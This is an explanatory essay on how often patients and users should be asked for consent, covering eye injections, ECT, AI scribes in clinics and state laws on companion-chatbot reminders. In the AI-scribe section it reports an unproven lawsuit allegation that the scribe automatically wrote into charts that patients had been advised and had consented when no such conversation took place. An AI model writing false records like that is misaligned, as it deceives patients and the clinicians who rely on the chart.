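Lynöe and Hoeyer (2005) argue that hospitals should not assume that giving patients more information will remedy poor understanding. They compare information to a drug. A small dose may do nothing and a larger one may work, but beyond some point a further increase brings little benefit and more side effects. They offer the comparison as a teaching aid and did not measure this relationship. A 1998 review, summarised in *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies*, partly supports them. It found that there seems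 to be an optimal amount of information about side effects, beyond which detail overburdens people. But more information in general went with greater awareness of the right to withdraw and of alternative treatments. So a hospital might do well to shorten its list of rare complications and say more about alternative treatments.

The content of the form also matters. *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice*, a systematic review, compares forms written for one operation with generic forms on which the doctor fills in the details. In one British orthopaedic unit, adding a specific form was associated with a rise in patients' understanding of their operation from under 60 percent to over 80 percent. The benefit was more limited in a randomised trial in prostate surgery, where patients with the specific form predicted the risk of another operation more accurately but were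 no better at judging how likely their symptoms were to improve.

### Eye injections

Walter is 78 and has wet macular degeneration, in which leaking blood vessels damage the centre of the retina. His clinic plans to inject a drug into his eye every month, perhaps for years. If patients like him had to sign a form before every injection, the clinic would spend much of its day on forms.

The Royal College of Ophthalmologists' *Consent and Checklist Recommendation* (2023) therefore advises British clinics to use one form for a series of injections. Before the first injection, a clinician explains the risks, the benefits, the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment, and Walter signs. The law sets no time limit on his consent, but the College's sample form, *Patient Agreement to Investigation or Treatment* (2023), has a renewal date after 36 months. The form also tells him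 that he can change his mind after signing. At every later visit, staff should check that he can still decide and still wants treatment, but they only have to record this in his notes.

If the clinic switches Walter to another drug, the College wants someone to discuss the change with him and record the reasons, but he does not have to sign again. *Aflibercept 8 mg treat-and-extend pathway*, guidance from a panel of British experts, is stricter. It recommends obtaining consent when the drug, the patient's condition, or the balance of benefit and risk changes, or when the dosage changes significantly. Even a move from 2 to 8 milligrams of the same drug counts as a material change. Both require someone to talk to Walter before the switch, and they may disagree less than they seem to, since the panel asks for renewed consent and the College mainly wants to avoid a new signature.

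The College also says that coming to the clinic and accepting an injection is evidence of consent. This is reasonable, because Walter could stay at home. But after two years of monthly visits he may come out of habit, which would make his attendance weaker evidence of what he wants.

Besides saving time, a single consent for the whole series lets a patient weigh its total risk against its total benefit. The sample form gives the chance of a severe infection as less than 1 in 1,000 procedures. If the true figure is 1 in 1,500, and each injection carries the same independent risk, then Walter's risk over 36 injections is 1 − (1 − 1/1,500)^36, or about 2.4 percent. One injection also does him little good without the others, so it makes sense for him to decide about the series as a whole. If the clinic asked him about one injection at a time, he would be told of a tiny risk each time and might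 never consider the total. The College's form has the same flaw, because it gives the risk of one procedure but is used for consent to many.

### Electroconvulsive therapy

In electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), doctors pass a small electric current through the brain of an anaesthetised patient to cause a brief seizure. They use it for severe psychiatric disorders and give it as a course of several treatments. The consent rules for ECT are much stricter than those for eye injections.

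In Western Australia, the *Chief Psychiatrist’s Standards for the Administration of Electroconvulsive Therapy (ECT) in WA* (2025) require consent to a specified number of treatments. Staff need new consent for another course and for any substantial change during a course, such as moving the electrodes. If an involuntary patient becomes voluntary between two treatments, staff must get that patient's consent before the next one.

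California also sets a time limit. Under section 5326.7 of its Welfare and Institutions Code, consent covers a stated maximum number of treatments over at most 30 days, after which the patient has to consent again in writing. Patients can withdraw consent before any treatment by saying so, and the withdrawal takes effect at once. Section 5326.75 extends these limits to voluntary patients. By contrast, a guidance chapter that HealthyPlace reposted as *Consent for ECT* allows six months between signatures for people who keep having ECT to prevent a relapse, unless state law requires otherwise. The reason given is that these patients have improved and already know the treatment.

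There are good reasons to ask for consent to ECT more often than for consent to eye injections. *Detail on criteria for audit of the use of electroconvulsive therapy*, from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England, lists cognitive impairment among the adverse effects doctors should anticipate. A patient whose memory suffers may not remember at the eighth treatment what the psychiatrist said before the first. If the treatment works, the patient will also be thinking more clearly than when they first agreed, and might weigh the side effects differently.

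Some hospitals ask for consent before each treatment. On the *Confirmation of consent* form from Kent and Medway Mental Health, an English health service, staff confirm that the patient's capacity has not changed, and the patient then agrees to "today's ECT treatment" (electroconvulsive therapy). The service could learn from counting how many patients refuse at this point. A few refusals each year would show that some patients use the question to turn down treatment. If nobody ever refused, the patients might all be content, or the question might have become a routine they no longer notice.

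Signing a form before every session is manageable for a short course of treatment. Many people with kidney failure have dialysis three times a week, which would mean about 156 signatures a year. A nurse could still ask before each session whether the patient feels well enough and wants to go ahead, which would usually take only a few seconds.

At the other extreme, a hospital can ask for consent to so much at once that the patient hardly decides anything. In *Quality of an Informed Consent Prior to a Surgical Intervention?*, a survey of 400 patients at a teaching hospital, 95.8 percent said they had signed a document allowing every kind of treatment during their stay, and 52.3 percent did not know the name of their operation. Hospitals also give many treatments without formally asking. Upadhyay, Beck and colleagues note that American hospitals must get informed consent for surgery and blood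 transfusions, but not for most of the medical treatments they give to inpatients.

### What prenatal screening shows about routine

Ploug and Holm worried about habitual consent to blood tests in pregnancy, and other ethicists raised similar concerns about non-invasive prenatal testing, which checks a sample of the woman's blood for signs of conditions such as Down's syndrome in the fetus. Because the test carries no risk of miscarriage, these ethicists feared that women would accept it as casually as a test for anaemia and then face a decision about ending the pregnancy that they had never thought about.

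Kater-Kuipers and colleagues (2018), in *Ethics of routine*, found that writers use "routinisation" for three different worries about this test. Some fear that women will choose without being properly informed. Others fear that once most women take the test, the rest will feel pressure to take it or to end an affected pregnancy. Still others fear the consequences for people with disabilities. Kater-Kuipers and colleagues conclude that the main arguments behind these worries lack empirical or moral support. But they want further debate about what informed choice requires as the test covers more conditions, and insist that parents must have real alternatives.

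Only the fear about uninformed choice concerns routinisation in Ploug and Holm's sense. More reflection would not solve the other two problems, because a woman could feel social pressure while thinking hard about her decision, and disabled people could lose support as a result of many careful choices.

Even when an offer is routine, the answer may not be. Van der Meij and colleagues (2019) reported that 42 percent of pregnant women in the Netherlands took this test in the first year that all of them could choose it as their first screening test. Women had to pay €175, which may have put some off. Even so, a health service can offer everyone the same test without nearly everyone saying yes. Similarly, Walter's clinic may give hundreds of injections a week by a fixed procedure, but that alone doesn't mean he has stopped thinking about his.

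### When to ask again

Under all this guidance, consent covers a course of treatment, and staff revisit it when something material changes. The ophthalmologist Amar Alwitry defends this rule in Eye News, arguing that consent lasts as long as the patient can still understand and recall the information and the risks and benefits have not materially changed. Most of the magazine's readers seem to agree that consent can cover a course of treatment. In a survey, 85.5 percent said one form can cover a series of treatments such as eye injections, and 62 percent said the consent can last for the entire treatment.

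The experiments on computer warnings suggest that patients are more likely to pay attention to a request that appears only when something has changed than to one that appears at every visit. Until something changes, Walter's first decision can count as consent for his later injections, as Asha's did for her later invoices.

The strongest objection is that the rule depends on someone noticing the change, and the changes that matter most may be gradual or known only to the patient. In an example from Alwitry, a patient starts treatment with fairly good sight and gladly accepts a 1 in 1,500 chance of a serious infection. Eighteen months and 15 injections later, he can only count fingers, and his sight is unlikely to improve. Alwitry thinks the original discussion no longer applies, and suggests having it again and getting a new signature. But if the patient's sight got slightly worse each month,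 nothing material may have seemed to change from one visit to the next.

Changes in what the patient wants are even harder for a doctor to see. As Doherty and colleagues explain, the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should know that this patient would. Walter might have put up with the injections so that he could keep driving, then given up his car. His doctor would only find out by asking him, so the doctor cannot rely only on a rule that says to ask after a material change.

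The College's check at every visit partly answers this objection, provided that staff ask the patient a real question and don't just record that he came. An expiry date helps with gradual change, but 36 months would have been far too long for the patient in Alwitry's example. A clinic could instead review the treatment after, for example, every six injections, and compare the patient's sight with what everyone hoped for at the start, not with his sight at the previous visit. This would add about two longer conversations a year for someone who has an injection every month.

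Asking again only helps if it involves a conversation. At the hospital that Doherty and colleagues studied, patients whose chemotherapy had changed sometimes arrived to find they had to wait for a doctor to sign a new form with them. A ward sister said they often got annoyed with the nurses, because they saw no point in it and wanted to get on with the treatment. A change of chemotherapy should reopen consent, but these patients had already come in expecting to have the new treatment. It would have been better to discuss the change before that day, when they could still easily have chosen something else.

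## AI note-takers in the consulting room

Walter's eye injection hardly changes from month to month, so a single consent can reasonably cover the series, but his conversations with the doctor do change. Suppose the clinic adopts an AI note-taker and Walter agrees to it in March, when they talk only about his eye. In April he mentions that he has been drinking more since he gave up his car. It is much less clear that his consent in March covers recording that conversation.

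### From recording to draft note

Health services call these programs ambient AI scribes because they listen in the background while doctor and patient talk. The doctor starts a recording in an app, often on a phone. Abridge, a company whose scribe many American hospitals use, advises doctors to put the phone between themselves and the patient, as Sisson reports in *Does AI belong in the exam room?* Software turns the speech into text, and most scribes also try to work out who said what. A large language model then drafts a clinical note, which the doctor should check and correct before adding it to the patient's record.

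AI scribes can benefit patients. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, studied 17 family doctors in the Toronto area, and ten said they could listen more actively because they no longer had to type. But scribes also record details a doctor would have left out. One doctor found that the scribe had listed heartburn, which a patient had mentioned in passing, as the main diagnosis. Another found that a man's note included his wife's sore leg.

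The audio often leaves the clinic. *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), which the law firm Potter Handy filed for patients suing two Californian health systems, alleges that Abridge's app sends the recording to outside servers for processing. Companies keep the data for different lengths of time. A doctor in New York recalled hearing from a product team that it would store the data for up to a year and study the transcripts to improve the technology. A clinic in San Diego allegedly told a patient that his recording would stay on the company's servers for about a month. Two patients who say yes to the same question from their doctors may therefore be permitting quite different things.

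### Why clinics ask at every visit

Clinics in some places have a legal reason to ask. California forbids recording a confidential conversation unless everyone in it agrees, and this generally applies to ambient scribes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. Each visit is a new conversation, and the patient may bring a different relative each time. UC San Diego Health therefore gets written consent once a year and spoken consent at every visit from everyone in the exam room, according to Sisson.

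New York, by contrast, generally lets one participant record a conversation without asking the others, but the hospital system NYU Langone has a policy of asking patients for spoken consent at the start of each visit. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, reviewed public documents from health care organisations and found that spoken consent was the most common method, followed by written forms. The companies that make scribes mostly left consent to the hospitals.

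Many patients seem to want to be asked for consent repeatedly. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026) reports a survey of 55 people at a British fracture clinic. It found that 43.6 percent wanted the clinic to ask every time it used an AI scribe, and another 21.8 percent wanted it to ask at every visit, which is nearly the same. Only 10.9 percent wanted to consent once for all future visits, and 21.8 percent preferred that the clinic not use a scribe at all.

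The survey is small, and some of its answers are hard to reconcile. Thirty-six people wanted repeated consent but only 28 said they wanted to know when a scribe was in use, so at least eight wanted to be asked repeatedly but did not say they wanted to know. Respondents also answered in a waiting room, before they had experienced being asked for consent many times.

### What patients agree to when they know more

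The best evidence on what patients mean to agree to when they say yes comes from Lawrence and colleagues' study of a pilot of ambient scribes at NYU Langone. They observed and interviewed 18 clinicians, and surveyed 103 patients who reported having had a visit with a scribe. After a brief description of the technology, 81.6 percent of the patients agreed to its use, but 55.3 percent agreed after a longer description that detailed the AI features, data storage and the companies involved.

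The survey was paid and took an hour, so its answers don't show how many patients would refuse in a clinic. An hour of questions about privacy could have made them more wary. The patients were also young, with an average age of 37, and four-fifths had a college degree. But if the same people answered both questions, which seems likely from the figures, at least 27 of the 84 who agreed when given the brief description withdrew their agreement after learning more.

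Sixty-one of the 103 patients also said they did not want their data shared with the company that makes the scribe. At least 42 of them must have been among the 84 who agreed after the brief description, so at least half of the people who agreed objected to something the technology may well involve. Some may have been thinking of the company selling their data or training its models on it, and would have accepted processing on its servers. Even so, a doctor could not safely infer from their agreement after the brief description that they accepted what would happen to the recording.

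This resembles the case of Vincent, who agreed to a needle without realising how wide it was. The patients knew that they were agreeing to a recording, but many apparently thought this covered less than the hospital did. Between 96 and 98 percent of them rated these things as important to their decision: where the audio went, how the hospital used it and who could hear it.

Abridge's suggested wording for doctors leaves most of this out. The doctor says that a tool will record the conversation to help with the note, explains that this lets the doctor pay more attention to the patient, and asks, "Is that okay with you?" The wording mentions a benefit, but not AI, the company or the servers. What the doctor does say is honest, and it is good that the wording ends with a question.

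### Time, and saying no to a doctor's face

Doctors have an obvious reason to prefer the short version, which saves time. One of the NYU Langone clinicians said that in a visit where every second counts, "a consent plus an explanation is a waste of time". A doctor at a rural walk-in clinic told Huang and colleagues that explaining the scribe to a new patient took two to five minutes. Appointments there usually lasted ten to fifteen minutes, so the explanation could take up to half the visit. Doctors also may not know the answers to patients' questions. The rural doctor didn't feel able to respond fully when patients with sensitive problems asked who could see their data.

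More time would not remove the awkwardness of refusing. "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" one clinician asked Lawrence and colleagues. A patient suggested that someone at the front desk should ask instead, so that people wouldn't feel pressure to agree. At the British fracture clinic, about a third of patients said a clinician's recommendation would make them more likely to consent, roughly half said it would make no difference, and a few said it would make them less likely. People may underestimate how much a doctor's presence affects them, so the true influence could be larger.

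Asking before the appointment has its own drawbacks. The clinician who doubted that patients would refuse in person added that people sometimes agree to pre-appointment forms without reading them. Another clinician thought it best to ask when pressing the record button, because anything else felt "sneaky somehow".

Lawrence and colleagues propose asking for consent in two steps. Before the visit, the hospital would tell patients about the scribe, for instance through its patient website, with details of the data, the company and how to opt out. The doctor would then confirm the patient's choice in the room, just before recording. Patients could also agree to a scribe for routine visits but not for mental health assessments. The researchers want this consent kept separate from the general treatment forms, where patients would probably sign it along with everything else.

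This division makes sense because patients would get the long explanation when they have time to read it and nobody is watching them, and the doctor's question could then take a few seconds. It also suits patients who come often, since the hospital could send a new explanation only when it changes the company or the terms. But the study did not test the proposal, and the parents who skimmed a plain-text privacy policy give little reason to think patients would read a long message from a hospital. The doctor would still have to check whether the patient had seen it.

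### What a low refusal rate can mean

Lawrence and colleagues cite an evaluation by Tierney and colleagues of more than 2.5 million uses of a scribe at Kaiser Permanente in California. Fewer than 0.5 percent of patients refused when the organisation followed standard procedures for notifying them, such as signs or a spoken explanation. In the NYU survey, by contrast, 18.4 percent did not agree even after the brief description.

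Kaiser's patients might be content. Three-quarters of the patients in the NYU survey were comfortable with their doctor using a scribe, and many people who slightly dislike the idea would not bother to object. If so, the low rate of objections is good news, and the survey overstates the opposition.

But the same rate could arise even if patients were not content. Some may walk past a sign without reading it, and so neither refuse nor agree. Others may not realise that they can refuse. One patient in the NYU survey wanted to know whether opting out was possible or whether this was how the office would work from now on. Others may object but find it too awkward to tell the doctor.

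Doctors can also lower the refusal rate by choosing whom to ask. Some clinicians at NYU Langone relied on a "gut feeling" to identify "the patients who won't like it", and did not use the scribe with them. A doctor in Toronto often didn't mention the scribe in very sensitive appointments, to avoid adding to the patient's stress. This is considerate, and patients who aren't recorded don't need to be asked. But if doctors elsewhere do the same, the refusal rate leaves out the patients most likely to refuse.

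A health system could test which explanation is right by having the front desk ask a random half of patients and the doctor ask the rest, using the same words. If refusals rose from 0.5 to 5 percent when the front desk asked, many patients would have agreed in the consulting room out of politeness. The health system could also ask patients as they leave whether they knew about the recording. If most had not known, the refusal rate would not measure what they wanted.

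### Changing one's mind during the visit

Neither of the proposed steps helps a patient who doesn't yet know what he is going to say. When Walter sat down in April, he may not have intended to talk about his drinking. Huang and colleagues argue that consent to a scribe may be better understood as "an ongoing negotiation across the encounter" than as a single agreement at the start.

The researchers spent time in clinics with five of their 17 doctors and had the other twelve talk through how they use an AI scribe, though most of the findings come from interviews. One doctor described a patient who agreed to the scribe and later, in a vulnerable state, asked to have it switched off. Another patient didn't want a very sensitive matter recorded, even after the doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor got the impression that the man didn't want anyone else to form an opinion of him,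 an objection that better data protection would not have addressed.

The study included no patients, so these are doctors' accounts of what patients were thinking, but they fit with what patients told Lawrence and colleagues. With a scribe running, 35 percent said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health, 41 percent about sexual health, and 52 percent about illegal activity. These patients might agree to every recording and then keep quiet about what they had come to discuss, which would make their care worse without showing up in the refusal rate.

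Huang and colleagues recommend a visible pause control and a clear sign that recording is under way. Both would help patients who remember that they may speak up, but the doctor could also offer to stop recording when the conversation turns private. Because this offer would be rare, patients would be unlikely to tune it out. For the pause to give patients control, the clinic also has to decide what happens to what has already been recorded. A patient who says something and then asks the doctor to stop recording probably wants that part deleted.

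### The suit against Sharp HealthCare

The record of consent is at issue in a lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare, a large health system in San Diego. Jose Saucedo, a patient, sued in San Diego Superior Court in November 2025 and asked to represent other patients in a class action. The account below comes from de Marco's description of his complaint in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, and no court has found it to be true.

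Sharp began using Abridge in April 2025. In July, Saucedo had an appointment at one of Sharp's Rees-Stealy clinics. He says nobody told him about a recording or gave him the chance to refuse, and that he found out only when he read his medical notes. According to the suit, Abridge automatically added statements to patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and had "consented", even when no such conversation had taken place.

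When Saucedo contacted Sharp, the suit alleges, the clinic apologised, acknowledged the recording, and told him the file could stay on Abridge's servers for about a month before deletion. The suit also alleges that Abridge's employees could review the audio. Saucedo's lawyers argue that Sharp broke California's recording law and its medical confidentiality law, which they say requires written authorisation before a clinic shares identifiable medical information with an outside company. He wants damages, corrected records, and an order to stop Sharp using the scribe without proper consent.

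Sharp may have used the scribe to record more than 100,000 patients, according to an estimate in the suit. The estimate does not cover how many charts contain a false statement, and some of those patients may well have agreed to be recorded. California law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so if a court found one violation for each of 100,000 patients, damages would total $500 million. Sharp has said that patient safety and privacy are its top priorities and that it cannot comment on pending litigation. Abridge did not respond to Sisson's request for comment.

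If the allegation is true, the false entries resemble those of the European websites that recorded a yes before visitors had chosen anything. They would also make the true entries weaker evidence, because a sentence that the software adds to every note does not show that the doctor asked. Such a sentence could not meet a duty like the European one to demonstrate consent.

Doctors have to check a draft before it enters the official record, so their review should have caught a false statement. But someone who approves dozens of notes a week, each with the same line about consent, will probably stop noticing it. One clinician at NYU Langone worried that doctors would review AI-written notes less carefully. A safer design would leave the field blank until the doctor fills it in, and offer "declined" and "not asked" alongside "agreed". The entry would then depend on something the doctor did, though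 doctors could still tick the wrong box out of habit.

In California, a lawful recording normally won't capture the patient's first yes, because the doctor has to get permission before recording. The doctor could solve this by asking again once the recording has started, but patients may have trouble getting the audio. In 2026 a judge in Washington State held that exam-room audio serves administrative purposes, much like a doctor's handwritten notes, and that patients have no right to it, according to the American Medical Association's report, *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. Under that approach, a patient who disputes the chart could have only their own memory of the visit to rely on.

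### Sutter Health, MemorialCare and later suits

On 8 April 2026, three patients filed a proposed class action in federal court against two other Californian health systems that use Abridge (Hughes, *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*). Christina Washington and Dennis Gueretta had been patients of Sutter Health, and Rebecca Matulic of MemorialCare. They allege that they discussed sensitive matters with their doctors without clear notice that an AI system would record the conversation or that the audio would leave the clinic. They rely on the federal Wiretap Act as well as the two Californian laws in the Sharp case.

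Potter Handy, the patients' law firm, says "meaningful, informed consent" was missing. That wording could support a broader argument than Saucedo's. If a patient had heard a brief description and said yes, a court might still have to decide whether that was enough, and the NYU survey suggests that the answer would matter to many people. Sutter said that it takes patient privacy seriously and evaluates and uses technology lawfully, while MemorialCare declined to comment, according to Developments Today's *A fast-growing clinical AI tool faces a legal test*.

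EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* described the Sharp case as still open after the second suit began. By early December 2026, no ruling had been reported in either case on whether the patients had consented.

More suits followed in the autumn. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor’s office* (O’Brien, 2026) reports on one under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. In Ohio, a parent sued Dayton Children's Hospital, alleging that it used Abridge without telling the family and let the company use recordings to improve its products. *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports that the hospital strongly disputes the allegations. Consent at every visit might not solve the problem raised by the second allegation, because a parent who agrees to the use of AI for the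 doctor's notes has not obviously agreed to let a company use the recording to improve its software.

### Which new rules give patients a choice

Some states now have rules for AI scribes, which differ in whether clinicians must ask patients for permission or only inform them. Since August 2026, Louisiana has required clinicians to tell patients aloud before recording. Rhode Island also requires that patients be notified. Both states generally let one participant record a conversation, so a doctor there could otherwise record a visit without the patient knowing. However, a duty to inform patients does not by itself give them a choice.

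A spoken disclosure is still better than a sign on the wall. It reaches patients who don't read signs, and it comes just before the recording, when they can object or decide what to leave unsaid. Patients who return often may stop paying attention to it, but by then they presumably know about the note-taker. The disclosure would be most useful to new patients and to relatives attending for the first time.

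The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that mental health providers increasingly use AI to record conversations. Some places have stricter rules for therapy. Under a 2025 Illinois law, a therapist who wants to use AI to record or transcribe a session must first tell the client in writing that AI will be used and why, and get the client's written consent. The client can revoke that consent, and accepting general terms does not count as consent. Both this law and California's rule that everyone must agree to a recording give clients a choice.

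Written consent is easier to prove than a spoken yes, but clients may forget it more easily. If a client signs in January and brings up an affair in June, the signature shows only that they knew about the recording in January. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told Sisson that patients should give consent more than once, separately from the other paperwork, and be able to take it back. Combining a signature with a short question at each session would meet all three conditions.

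Requiring consent does not determine what happens to a patient who refuses. The clinic could type the notes as before, or it could tell the patient to find another doctor, which would leave little real choice where there are few doctors. Doctors could, however, turn Louisiana's disclosure into a real request without any change in the law by adding "Is that okay with you?" and being willing to type the notes if the patient says no.

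## Recurring reminders that a chatbot is not human

Several US states now require operators of companion chatbots, programs that keep up a friendly or romantic relationship with a user, to remind users repeatedly that they are not talking to a human. A doctor who announces an AI note-taker can go on to ask whether the patient minds, but no such question follows these reminders. The user reads the reminder and then carries on or leaves.

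Nobody has to answer these notices, so they show the effect of repeating information by itself. Someone who understood the first notice and still remembers it learns nothing new from the hundredth, because the information is the same. If later notices help that person, it must be by bringing to mind something they know but aren't thinking about.

### The intervals compared

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require operators to tell users they are talking to an AI, but only some require them to repeat the disclosure during a long conversation. Utah has a separate law for mental-health chatbots, and the EU has a general rule in Article 50 of its AI Act.

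| Rule | What triggers a notice | Interval during use | Users covered | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, mental-health chatbots | First access, a return after seven days away, or a question from the user about AI | None | All users in the state | 7 May 2025 |
| New York | Start of an interaction (once a day is enough), then continued use | At least every three hours | Everyone using an AI companion for personal purposes | 5 November 2025 |
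| California, SB 243 | Minors: use of the chatbot, then continued use. Others: a risk that a reasonable person would think it human | Minors: at least every three hours. Others: none | Users the operator knows are minors; others only where that risk exists | 1 January 2026 |
| EU, Article 50 | First interaction, at the latest | None | Everyone, unless the AI is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Start of every interaction, then continued use | At least every three hours | All users | 1 January 2027 |
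| California, Adam's Law | Extended use | "Periodically" | Under-18s, or everyone if the operator does not determine ages | 1 July 2027 |

Rules with the same three-hour interval can require different numbers of notices. Suppose Felix talks to a companion chatbot for half an hour every morning and every evening. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires the operator to show him the opening notice only once a day, or 365 times a year. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Commercial Law* (2026) has no daily cap, so he would get 730. He would not see a three-hour notice in either state unless the operator counted his two chats as one continuing interaction, and neither law defines "continuing".

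If Felix's chatbot offered therapy in Utah, he might see only one notice. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) requires the notice again only after a week's absence or when the user asks about AI. Someone who visits every ten days would therefore see it every time. This makes sense if the worry is that people forget what they are talking to, but less sense if the worry is attachment, because daily users are probably the most attached.

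California has already moved away from the three-hour reminder. The early version of SB 243 analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee would have repeated the notice to all users. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) kept the repetition only for known minors and required operators to suggest a break as well. In September 2026 the state passed Adam's Law, which deletes that rule. The text on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) replaces it with a notice "reinforced periodically during extended interactions". It also adds default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day, which only a parent can change, so a child on those settings would never reach a three-hour reminder.

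California may require no recurring reminder for the first half of 2027. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that most of its new duties start on 1 July. The old reminder requirement seems to lapse in January, and its replacement seems to start in July.

Article 50 sets no interval for reminders. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) advise that a single prominent notice will probably be enough in most cases, and warn that too many disclosures can produce "banner blindness". They also say periodic reminders are likely to be necessary for AI companions, for children and other vulnerable people, and for conversations in which users may be in distress. The guidelines are not binding, and in July the European Commission (2026) approved only their content,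 leaving formal adoption for later.

### Why legislators want the message repeated

In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, the New York legislator Alex Bores says that people know they are talking to an AI, but "you start to treat it like it is a human". The reminder is supposed to interrupt that process before it turns into emotional attachment. Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement, posted by Flack Broadcasting as *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, puts the notices under the heading "Interrupt extended use". That is a different aim, since someone could take a break without becoming any less attached.

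Representative Tina Spears, one of the sponsors in Rhode Island, was more concerned with what users think the chatbot is. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots and AI use* (2026), she says that many users feel as if they are talking to a friend or therapist, although a chatbot does not meet a trained therapist's professional standards.

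A reminder could therefore correct a false belief, weaken an attachment, or get someone to stop for the night. The three-hour interval suits only the last purpose. Felix could grow very attached over a year of half-hour chats without ever seeing a reminder, while someone who spends a single Sunday on a role-play would see at least one.

The required message also contains less than some of its supporters wanted. An earlier bill on the New York State Senate's website required bold capitals in at least sixteen-point type and a second sentence stating that the companion cannot feel human emotion. The enacted law requires only a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. Rhode Island's rule is the same, although the explanatory note attached to its act still describes a notice about emotions. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of chatbot use and well-being, recommends that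 systems that invite people to confide in them make it explicit that the chatbot is not a person, has no feelings, and cannot replace human care. The study found lower well-being among people who disclosed more to chatbots they used for companionship, but this may be because unhappy people have more to confide.

### The case against reminders

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, think the reminders may do nothing or do harm. Michigan State University (2026) describes their paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* as a commentary, so it draws on other people's studies rather than a new experiment.

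University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes researchers who argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to, and become strongly attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge or tease them, or turn their school or workplace against them. The researchers think a reminder could even strengthen the attachment by encouraging people to confide more, since confiding in someone makes people feel closer to them. For example, someone who reads "You are not talking to a human" might feel safer telling the chatbot about a divorce.

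Bores could accept that users already know a chatbot is not human and still defend the reminder. People in a cinema know that the actors are acting, but they cry anyway. If someone switched on the lights mid-film, most of them would stop crying, though they would have learned nothing. The disagreement is about whether attachment to a chatbot depends on similar absorption. If it does, interruptions might slow the attachment. If Felix is attached because the chatbot is patient, always available and unable to gossip, the reminder draws his attention to one of the things he likes about it. Laestadius told The Independent that the evidence does not currently support the idea that remembering a chatbot is not human would prevent attachment.

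Their other objection is that a reminder can hurt, for example when someone who turned to a chatbot out of loneliness is told, while talking about being alone, that it is not human. University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* reports that the researchers expect less harm in less emotional conversations. Campos-Castillo also points to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. One case cannot show what a reminder would have done, but it is a reason not to assume that knowing a chatbot is not human keeps people safe.

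A timed notice due at three hours appears whether the user is discussing football or a bereavement. New York and Rhode Island prescribe the interval and the basic message but not the exact words, so an operator could make the notice gentler or show it early, at a natural pause. Both states separately require a referral to crisis services, which is triggered by a user expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm rather than by a timer.

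### What researchers have measured

No published trial appears to have tested the reminder intervals set by law. Such a trial would compare users who get a reminder at the start of each session or every three hours with similar users who get none, and measure their beliefs, attachment, time spent or well-being. The closest experiments, from 2025 and 2026, either tested single notices or followed people for weeks without varying any reminder.

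*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) provides the best evidence that users already know a chatbot is not human. About 1,500 people discussed a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. One group saw no label, a second saw an AI label before the chat, and a third saw a disclosure of the chatbot's persuasive intent. Afterwards, 98 percent of the first group and 99 percent of the other two said they had talked to an AI chatbot, so the label had almost no misunderstanding to correct. Disclosing the intent to persuade, which participants could not take for granted, did make the chatbot less persuasive.

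These were single conversations about policy, so they cannot show what people feel after six months with a companion chatbot. Even 2 percent of a million people would be 20,000, although that figure includes anyone who answered "not sure" or clicked carelessly. For users who are really confused, the most useful rule may be the requirement in Utah's law and the European guidelines that a chatbot disclose what it is when asked.

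In the same experiment, 29.5 percent of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one. If Felix and an operator disagreed about whether he had received a notice, his memory would be poor evidence either way.

It is less clear whether people stop noticing a repeated AI notice. Attention to identical computer warnings falls quickly, and the same may well happen with a daily notice that never changes its wording. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), which studied warnings that AI answers may be wrong, suggests that users treat banners at the top of the screen as routine background text. But its evidence for this is thin. Participants who saw a top banner rated its influence at 3.11 on average, while those who saw no disclaimer gave an average rating of 3.12, and it is unclear what the second group was rating. More interestingly, some participants took the warning as a sign of honesty and trusted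 the AI more.

On attachment, *CompanionSim* (2026), which uses synthetic data to study human–AI relationships, found that chatbots tended to score slightly lower on humanlikeness, likability and emotional trust when they referred to themselves as AIs. The association was about −0.15 for humanlikeness and −0.06 for emotional trust. This doesn't show that the self-references lowered the scores, because a chatbot may mention being an AI mostly in conversations that are already going badly.

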